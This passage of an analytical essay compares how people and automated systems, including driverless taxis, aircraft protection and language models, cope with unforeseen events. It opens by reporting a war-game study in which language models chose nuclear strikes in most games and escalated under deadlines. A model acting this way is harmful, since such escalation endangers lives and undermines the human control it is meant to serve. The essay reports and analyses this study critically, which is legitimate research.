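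In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they chose from a ladder of actions from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, usually in a limited strike, and no model gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no time limit but escalated sharply as a deadline approached.

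These games can refute a claim that models would never choose to use nuclear weapons. They can also show which features of a situation make a model more likely to escalate, and the effect of the deadline should concern anyone who wants a machine to decide because time is short. But we can't infer from them how often a model would launch in reality, because the models may have treated the exercise as fiction, in which crises usually get worse, and all three have since been superseded. Human players also do things in war games that they might not do in office, so a fair comparison between models and people would require people to play the same game.

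The games are also a poor imitation of Thule, where the radar reports were wrong. Payne's games included accidents, in which an action turned out more violent than the one the model had chosen, but the models received accurate reports of what had happened. A closer test would give a model false radar reports whose cause it could find only by requesting information it had not been given, such as how long the echoes took to return.

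### Who chose the surprise

In all of these experiments, someone decided beforehand what would be unfamiliar. This is clearest in the ARC games, whose designers wrote every rule and revised or left out any game that proved too difficult for people. Every game was therefore sure to have a solution that an ordinary person could find, but a fault in a reactor may not.

The tests still measure whether models can solve hidden puzzles that their developers did not know, which critics had said was impossible. Many accidents likewise surprise a system and its makers but not everyone. The moonrise was also such an event, since some radar engineers already knew about echoes from the moon. Test cases cannot be collected for events that nobody has thought of.

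WILDS comes a little closer, since Koh and colleagues chose the extra hospital but not how its slides would differ. Engineers could go further by freezing a system and running it alongside a real plant or vehicle, without giving it control, and recording what it would have done. Nobody would have chosen the events it faced, but unfamiliar ones would be rare, so engineers would have to run the trial for a very long time to learn much.

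## Experiments on people facing surprises

In calling for human supervision, Thompson assumes that a person would handle an unlisted situation better than the machine. Psychologists have studied how people handle surprises mostly in airline pilots, because a flight simulator can produce an emergency without endangering anyone.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The emergencies included engine failures, sudden changes of wind, and stalls, in which the wings lose lift because the air meets them at too steep an angle. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones in training, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).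 When the same emergencies arose in circumstances the pilots had not practised, they often struggled or made critical errors. Geven attributed this to ordinary drills, which never require pilots to recognise an emergency because they already know which one is coming.

These were new combinations, since the pilots knew the emergency and the correct response but the circumstances were new. Casner and colleagues did not measure how surprised the pilots were. So in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once as a surprise. Half had the surprise first.

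For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots that it would happen as they passed a landmark. For the surprise, they said that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of motion, had begun. Just before the stall they asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, which drew their eyes away from the instruments. The pilots took 2.0 seconds to respond to the expected stall and 4.1 seconds to respond to the surprise. They also followed the recovery procedure less closely:

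| Step | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down enough, and pull up gently enough, to avoid a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Yet every pilot recovered, and none came close to a safety limit. Pilots lost about 1,700 feet of altitude on average when the stall surprised them, compared with 1,500 when they expected it. The extra 200 feet would hardly matter at cruising altitude but might be fatal near the ground. Some of the delay probably came from the pilots looking away rather than from surprise itself, as Landman and colleagues acknowledge.

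### Startle and surprise

Psychologists distinguish startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, from surprise, a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. A loud bang can startle someone who knew it was coming, while a slowly drifting instrument can surprise a pilot without startling them. Surprise should slow people down because they have to replace their understanding of the situation before they can act. One pilot in the stall experiment described having a different "mental image" of the task and needing to switch.

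The effects of startle may outlast the reflex. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that startle can disrupt complex movements for up to 10 seconds and impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of startle from those of surprise. While 26 pilots flew eight simulated scenarios, they heard a series of numbers and clicked once for odd and twice for even.

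Pilots' answers were 0.049 seconds slower for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. The difference between the bottom and top of the startle scale would be only about 0.2 seconds, much less than the two-second delay in the stall experiment. Flying the aircraft by hand after an engine failure slowed answers by more than 0.2 seconds. However, answer times measured the pilots' spare attention, not how well they flew, and Chen and colleagues note that their events may have been too easy to explain to need much rethinking.

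The urgency of a surprise also seems to affect how well pilots respond. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025), Peng, Niu and colleagues report that 27 trainee pilots kept less accurately to their height, speed and heading after an unexpected stall than after an instrument failure. But a stall makes an aircraft lose height whoever is flying it, so this comparison partly measures the event itself. Peng and colleagues also note that earlier experiments had conflicting results. In one, pilots landed successfully less often when an engine failure was unexpected, while another found no significant difference.

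### A number for unfamiliar tasks

Safety engineers sometimes need to estimate how often a person will fail, for example when they calculate the risk of an accident at a chemical plant. One method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams introduced in Britain in the 1980s. The analyst first picks the closest of nine types of task, each with a nominal probability of error. The probability is 0.55 (range 0.35 to 0.97) for a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences, and 0.02 for a routine, highly practised and rapid task.

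The analyst then adjusts the figure for conditions that make errors more likely:

probability of error = nominal probability × product, over every condition, of ((E − 1) × p + 1)

Here E is the most a condition can multiply the probability of error, and p is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies. E is 17 for unfamiliarity and 11 for shortage of time. Suppose the analyst sets p at 0.5 for unfamiliarity and 0.2 for shortage of time in a routine task with a base error probability of 0.02. The factors are 16 × 0.5 + 1 = 9 and 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3, so the probability of error is 0.02 × 9 × 3 = 0.54. This is almost the same as the figure for a totally unfamiliar task, but it depends heavily on the two values of p the analyst chose.

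Williams and a colleague later searched about 35,000 papers for data on human error and found 175 usable sources, most of which agreed with the original figures. In tests that Barry Kirwan published in 1996 and 1997, assessors used HEART and two similar methods to estimate error rates that Kirwan already knew. About 72 percent of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. That accuracy is useful for distinguishing one error in 100 from one in 100,000, but an estimate of 0.55 would count as accurate even if the true rate were 0.055.

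Error rates for unfamiliar tasks are especially hard to measure, because anyone who repeats a task often enough to give an error rate becomes familiar with it. Analysts therefore have to combine results from different people, and often from different tasks, that may have little in common. The 0.55 error rate is best treated as a reason not to assume that an operator will resolve the problem. It doesn't show that a machine would do better, since a controller whose variables cannot represent the problem may fail every time.

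### Bainbridge's ironies

The people in these experiments had been flying regularly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes the human operator's position worse. Designers automate a process because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

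Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Research on vigilance had shown that even a motivated person cannot watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. And if the computer was installed because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot easily check its decisions as it makes them.

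The second job requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may therefore have lost the skill to control it by the time it fails. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which they learn by controlling it and cannot get at once from a display. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training people. Forty years later, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in aviation. Engineers have removed most known causes of accidents, so crews increasingly face the unknown ones, after automation has distanced them from the controls.

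Later evidence supports the claim about thinking more than the claim about manual skill. Casner and colleagues' *Retention of Manual Flying Skills* (2014) cites earlier research in which pilots who had gone four months without practice could still handle an aircraft well, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. In their own experiment with 16 airline pilots, basic control skills had also held up fairly well, but the thinking needed for manual flying had declined more, especially in pilots who did not closely follow what the automation was doing.

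Automation that leaves pilots out of practice can make a system safer or less safe overall. Suppose practised pilots would mishandle one of 100 emergencies. If automation handles 95 of the 100 correctly, out-of-practice pilots face the other five. If they mishandle 10 percent of those, the expected number of failures falls from 1 to 0.5. If they mishandle 30 percent, it rises to 1.5. The result depends on how many hard cases remain for people and how much skill they have lost, and Bainbridge's argument includes no estimate of either.

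### Taking back control of a car

Experiments on automated driving measure how long people take to resume control. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers in a simulator take over when they felt ready. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds and were longer when they had been reading. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

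A car at 20 metres per second travels 54 metres in 2.7 seconds. If it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops after another 33 metres, or about 87 metres in total. With the automatic braking rule described earlier, it needed only 43 metres. The remote staff who assist driverless taxis are at a further disadvantage because they are not in the car.

A quick response may also be a poor one. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with five seconds' warning acted sooner than drivers with seven, but checked their mirrors less and braked more. In a 2014 experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking back control. Average takeover time is therefore a poor measure of when a person is ready to deal with something unusual.

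Drivers who keep their eyes on the road can still crash when automation fails. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes, after which it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers attentive. Even so, 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the obstacle. They had the information they needed and recognized what they saw, but half an hour of good performance had apparently led them to expect the car to deal with it.

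### Training for what nobody has listed

Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies how people work with machines, calls events that nobody has ever met "blue swans". Black swans surprised Europeans but were familiar in Australia. Blue swans don't exist anywhere, though anyone can imagine one. Some other events have not even been imagined. Hancock and colleagues say that "what is unknown cannot be trained for", and that once pilots have practised a response to a particular event, that response no longer shows they can adapt.

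Instructors can still teach general habits. One course taught pilots to relax physically after a shock, say aloud what they could see, hear, feel and smell, and then question their assumptions. The 19 pilots who completed it became better at gathering information in the simulator. But in a follow-up, only a small percentage had used the technique when something unexpected happened at work.

Varied practice has had a larger effect. Several researchers from the stall experiment trained 20 airline pilots to handle engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Ten practised each failure repeatedly, knowing what would happen. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order, while the timing, wind and affected side varied, and at first they had to work out what had gone wrong. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes.

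In the test, one engine lost power and the rudder later became weak. The pilots also had to land, which they had not practised with these faults. Below about 80 knots, the remaining controls could not keep the aircraft straight if the good engine was at high power, so pilots had to stay above that speed or use little power. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. Three pilots in that second group added power when they began to lose control, which made things worse.

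The samples were small, and the test came straight after the practice. The difference was still large, and it shows that the chance of error depends on a person's preparation as well as on the event. But the test used a new combination of faults that both groups had practised separately. In another test, the airspeed indicator drifted away from the true speed, a fault neither group had practised, and the group with varied practice did not identify it significantly faster. Varied training may therefore teach people the principles behind the faults they practise without making them better at handling surprises in general.

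### What people do well and badly

Pilots in the airspeed test also reinterpreted their situation. Of the 19 with valid results, 18 worked out that the instrument was wrong, although the obvious interpretation was that the aircraft was slowing down. They could tell by comparing the indicated airspeed with the aircraft's pitch, its speed over the ground and the feel of the controls. They took about two minutes on average, by which time the indicated airspeed was more than 100 knots too low. A computer could make the same comparison almost at once, but only if its programmers had thought to include it.

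People can also draw on knowledge from outside the control system. Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022), in *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, interviewed 50 airline pilots about events that no procedure suited. The pilots described adapting procedures meant for something else and reasoning from how the aircraft's systems worked. One drew on an earlier electrical fire to identify the cause of some smoke. A person might deal with a new kind of event in these ways, but the interviews can't establish how often they work, because they rely on what pilots remember doing. Most of these pilots also thought they handled surprises well.

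The experiments rarely measure people's judgement when no procedure applies, because researchers need a known correct response to score, such as the response to a stall or to an obstacle in front of a car. They are therefore better evidence of people's weaknesses in speed and vigilance. Most of the evidence about judgement comes from real crews and operators, some of whom improvised skilfully while others made matters worse. People may not always be better than AI systems at unfamiliar problems, since AI systems now do better than most people at the ARC games.

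Simulator results may overstate people's abilities as well. Participants in a simulator experiment know that they cannot die and expect something to go wrong within the hour, whereas an airline pilot may go years without a serious failure. In the stall experiment, the pilots had just practised eight recoveries, including four from stalls, so the fact that all 20 recovered is little guide to how a crew that last practised months ago would perform. Researchers can convincingly deceive each participant only about once, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already done so earlier in the experiment.

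Some features of the experiments may instead understate how well airline pilots handle surprises. Chen and colleagues tested pilots alone in a light aircraft, while airline pilots normally fly a type they know well and have a colleague who can take the controls or question a mistaken diagnosis. Two pilots might recover from a surprise faster than one, unless both accept the first explanation either of them offers.

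## Driverless cars on public roads

On public roads, machines and people meet surprises that no experimenter chose. Driverless taxis have now driven far enough that researchers can compare their average crash rate with that of human drivers, and can also study the particular events the cars handled badly. These two kinds of evidence can lead to different conclusions. The crash rate doesn't count mistakes such as driving into a closed lane without crashing, and a single alarming crash shows very little about how often such crashes happen.

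### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The latest comparison by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, covers about 271 million miles that its cars drove with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company takes the average crash rate of human drivers in those areas and works out how many crashes they would have had over the same distance. It counts every crash its own cars were in, whoever was at fault. The published reductions imply roughly these numbers:

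| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,030 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo's count in the last row is only three, so chance could have affected it considerably. A fleet that averages nearly nine such crashes over this distance could still have only three. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count alone, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent.

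Waymo has an interest in showing that its cars are safe, but outside researchers have also found that they crash less than human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The institute compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but its rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re is only partly independent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found injury claims over 25.3 million miles were 92 percent lower than for drivers in general, and 90 percent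 lower than for people driving the newest cars.

These comparisons have limits. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a sober taxi driver. Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo sometimes suspends service in storms, when other people keep driving. Earlier versions of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets, so they are poor evidence about freeways.

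Average crash rates mostly reflect familiar situations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles in which the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Automated systems have a clear advantage there because phones don't distract them, but this advantage may be of little use on a flooded road.

### How much the miles can prove

Deaths are rare enough that even a very long record says little about them. Suppose that fatalities occur at random at a rate of r per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). If r were so high that this probability was below 5 percent, a record without deaths would be surprising, so the upper bound on r at 95 percent confidence is the value that solves

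e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives r = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3/n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this rule in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. To show that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

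Waymo's much larger fleet has nearly covered the required distance, recently driving about 15 million miles a month. But its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human figure of 1.09 also includes deaths in crashes where one driver was blameless. With one death in the record, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

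The rule gives only an upper bound. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner, so the injury figures are more convincing than any claim about deaths.

All of these calculations assume that the rate stays the same. Waymo changes its software often, so some of its miles were driven by versions it no longer uses. It also moves into new cities and onto new kinds of road, where the rate may differ. Miles driven on quiet streets in Phoenix don't show how the car would handle a flood.

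### Why first encounters keep happening

Imagine two fleets that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. For the first fleet it is always the same one, say a certain type of barrier, so engineers discover it within the first few million miles and repair the software. The second fleet faces 1,000 different hazards, each of which turns up once in a billion miles. After 270 million miles it has met only

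1,000 × (1 − e^(−0.27)) ≈ 237

of them. Even if the engineers have perfectly repaired every one, 763 remain, and the fleet meets a new one every 1.3 million miles on average. At 15 million miles a month, that is 11 or 12 first encounters a month.

Real roads lie between the two, but Waymo's recalls look more like the second. A recall here is a formal report of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, and the company usually fixes the defect with new software. Waymo's first six recalls concerned a pickup truck under tow, a utility pole, gates and chains, school buses, flood water, and construction zones.

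Cars in a fleet run the same software, so they can also make the same mistakes. In December 2023, a Waymo hit the pickup that was facing backwards behind a tow truck, and a second Waymo hit the same pickup a few minutes later. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Suppose that one human driver in 1,000 would misread a particular row of cones. If seven drivers judged it independently, the chance of all seven getting it wrong would be 1 in 10²¹. If seven cars ran the same software and received much the same view, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000.

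### A pedestrian outside a crossing

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at about 44 miles an hour and was over 100 metres away, more than twice the distance it needed to stop.

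The software classified the woman first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. It never treated her as a pedestrian crossing the road, because its designers had not allowed for people doing so away from a marked crossing. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before slowing down. Uber had added that delay because of false alarms, and had switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking. The human supervisor had been looking at a phone.

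The software had categories for pedestrians and a map of the crossings, but nothing that covered a pedestrian away from a crossing. That combination was new only to the software. Prediction failed first, then the emergency response, and then the person serving as the last fallback. A simpler rule that braked for any solid object on a collision course, whatever its category, might well have saved the pedestrian.

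### A fallback that dragged a person

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began a fallback manoeuvre to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

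Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions. Here it did harm, because the software treated the space under the car as empty. Engineers whom Cruise hired to review the crash found that a side camera had shown the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of them. The part of the system that chose to pull over apparently had no way to represent a person trapped under the car, so the event was of a new kind for it. The engineers thought that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on, though the human driver who first hit her fled.

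California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

### Seven thousand dark signals

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, which cut power to nearly a third of the city, tested a different fallback. When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote assistant, a person who sees the car's camera images and answers its question. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams.

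A queue of this sort can grow quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and no car waits. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a car that requests help has 600 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. The waiting cars then block other cars, which may also request help.

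Each car faced a familiar situation, dark traffic signals, and the software's rule for them worked. The remote assistance failed when the cars sent more confirmation requests than ever before. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith objects that a car that pauses in a lane of traffic, in a way no human driver would, has not reached a safe state. Smith adds that the conditions were unusual but foreseeable, and suspects that companies have poor methods for deciding which requests to answer first. Some of the stationary taxis were blocking one another, so an assistant might have had to move one car before another could follow instructions. That is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

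Waymo eventually had its cars park and brought them back to the depots in waves. It then gave the whole fleet information about power outages so that the cars would request human checks less often. The update shortens the queue of requests by removing some of those checks, which is reasonable if the cars were nearly always right about dark signals. The number of dark signals they crossed suggests that they were.

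### Detecting a flood and driving on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept driving. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars.

Water on the road is a familiar condition that varies in depth, so this case is best described as a new range. Because the car had detected the water, the failure was in its decision.

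Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This did not improve the cars' ability to handle floods, and it is only as reliable as the forecast. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* lists two Waymos that had trouble on flooded San Francisco streets on 18 November, one that blocked an intersection and one that was disabled. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 that morning.

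### Closed lanes

Freeway construction was Waymo's most persistent problem of the year. The table uses NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the spring, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) for the autumn recall, number 26E086.

| Dates in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes or zones | What Waymo did next |
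|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | 7 in the Bay Area | Stopped freeway driving; put new software in every affected car by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway driving nationwide; filed a recall on 19 November |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. In the Bay Area they drove between cones into a construction zone, and Waymo gave two possible reasons. The software may have failed to recognise the zone, or it may have put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. The first would be a failure of perception and the second a failure of decision.

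The cars can represent cones, signs and lanes, but each work site arranges them differently, so these were new combinations. The June software was meant to improve recognition, give construction zones a higher priority, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. By October the problem had come back. The layouts were new, but the company had known about the hazard for six months, so it is hard to call closed lanes unprecedented.

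California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman, quoted by Rivers, cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" and called the driverless freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. The company was still working on a fix at the end of November.

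The published details do not all agree. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV dated an entry by three cars on Highway 101 to 5 November, whereas the recall report lists three entries on 9 November. It is unclear whether these were the same cars. Rivers puts the autumn recalls at 4,488 cars each. A report listed in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871, a figure probably copied from the June recall, which was exactly that size and covered only one generation of the system.

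Waymo said that the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents, so the incidents do not appear in the crash statistics. But people work behind those cones and rely on traffic to stay out. The 24 entries without an injury are weak reassurance because, by the rule of three, they are compatible with an injury in as many as one entry in eight.

### Instructions from the police

Another incident that month, on Interstate 280, involved a traffic break. In a traffic break, the highway patrol slows a whole freeway by weaving a car across all the lanes with its lights on, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. A Waymo tried to get past, and according to Rivers it moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

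In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting a traffic break for the first time. It was confusing, but the police officer swerving across the road with lights on clearly didn't want anyone to race past, so Hogan slowed down and stayed behind. This is good evidence that a person can handle some new kinds of event by asking what the other driver wants. If the Waymo's planner could represent the patrol car only as a slow vehicle with flashing lights, then the traffic break was a new kind of event for it, and driving around the car was a reasonable response given that representation. Waymo has not published enough about the software to show whether the planner was limited in this way.

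A second recall on 19 November dealt with intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. The car had obeyed the officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. This was a new combination of two common conditions, hand signals and a blocked view. A person would normally assume that an order to stop still holds when a bus passes in front of the officer. The weak point seems to have been the car's estimate of the situation, which has to include things it can no longer see. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

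### Standards for hazards nobody has listed

In all of these cases the cars followed their software. Older safety standards for cars deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that remain when everything works as designed, because the specification has gaps or the sensors and software have limits.

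The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers change the design or restrict where the car may drive until the risk is acceptable. They must also search for unknown ones, for instance by driving long distances, trying random variations in simulation, and analysing what might confuse each sensor. Any they find move into the known group. Developers must give evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and keep monitoring the cars once they are in service. They don't have to find every hazardous scenario, which would be impossible.

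The same arithmetic limits what that evidence can show. If a company drives 10 million miles without finding a new hazardous scenario, it can be 95 percent confident that such scenarios occur no more than 0.3 times per million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 15 million miles a month might still encounter four or five.

Simulation can speed up the search for "unknown unsafe events". *TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator meant to uncover them and tests it on Autoware, an open-source driving program. In about 6,000 runs, Autoware crashed roughly once every 240 miles, around 2,000 times as often as a human driver. But the simulator gave Autoware perfect information about every signal and nearby object, so the test covered only planning and could not have revealed recognition failures, such as failing to recognise a row of cones.

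UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard includes long lists of prompts to remind developers of things they may have overlooked, and an independent assessor checks the argument. The company must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken once the cars are on the road that would show if a step in the argument is wrong.

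Suppose a safety case assumes that a car enters a closed freeway lane at most once in 100 million miles. Eight entries in five weeks would show that the assumption is false, even if nobody was hurt, and the company would have to revise its argument. An indicator like this works only for hazards that somebody has already identified. For unidentified hazards, a company can count surprises of every kind and check whether they are becoming rarer, much as the Good-Turing method is used for anomalies in a plant. Both standards are voluntary in the United States, and neither provides a way to know which hazards are missing. They treat ignorance as something to estimate and reduce, which seems right when the first encounter with a hazard is usually survivable.

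### What a fix achieves

Human drivers hardly learn from rare events. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, at roughly 900,000 miles per lifetime. In the example with 1,000 hazards, a person would meet about one of them in a lifetime and would almost never meet the same one twice. A fleet needs to meet each hazard only once, provided that engineers notice the problem and properly fix how the software responds. The June software reached every affected car within two weeks, but there is no equivalent way to pass on a lesson to 200 million human drivers.

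The repair does not always work. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing. By then every car had the new software. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began to investigate the remedy in November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it. School buses are among the most predictable things on an American road, so unforeseeable events do not explain these failures. Like the closed-lane cases, they suggest that engineers sometimes fix the version of a problem they have seen without fixing closely related ones.

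An update can also introduce a mistake, which will reach every car as quickly as a fix would. Companies can limit this risk by releasing new software to a few cars first, but the other cars then keep the old problem for longer.

Surprises may not become less frequent overall, even when repairs succeed. In the example, each repair removes a thousandth of the original danger. If a company halves the number of surprises per mile while its fleet grows fivefold, the public will see two and a half times as many, although each passenger is safer.

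So far the surprises have mostly harmed one person at a time or nobody, and the companies could stop their cars while they worked out what to do. Thompson's objection applied to systems that can't be corrected after a failure. A fleet could come closer to that situation if something disabled thousands of cars at once. Bryant Walker Smith points out that if the San Francisco blackout had also brought down the mobile networks, remote assistants could not have reached the cars. If that happened after an earthquake, stationary taxis might block streets that ambulances needed, and the fleet's mileage on ordinary days would be almost no help in predicting how well it would cope.

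## Aircraft, nuclear plants and missile warning: the record of automatic protection

Aircraft, reactors and missile forces are closer to the systems Thompson had in mind than driverless taxis are, because one failure can kill hundreds of people or contaminate a whole district. Engineers have relied on automatic protection in all three for decades. Official investigators may spend years studying a case where the protection failed, while a case where it worked often gets no more than a press release.

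### Pulling up before the ground

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, determines when to take control from the pilot by continuously comparing a predicted flight path with a profile of the ground from stored elevation data (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). As soon as the predicted path touches that profile, the autopilot starts a roll and pull-up at about 5 g.

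An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 190 metres if it needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright. It then pulls up at 5 g, which after subtracting gravity leaves an acceleration of roughly 40 metres per second squared to curve its path upwards. The curve has a radius of 250² ÷ 40 ≈ 1,560 metres, so the aircraft loses another 210 metres before it is level. The automatic system therefore has to act at about 400 metres above the ground, or about 1,100 metres in a 60-degree dive. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada, where the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet (800 and 1,200 metres).

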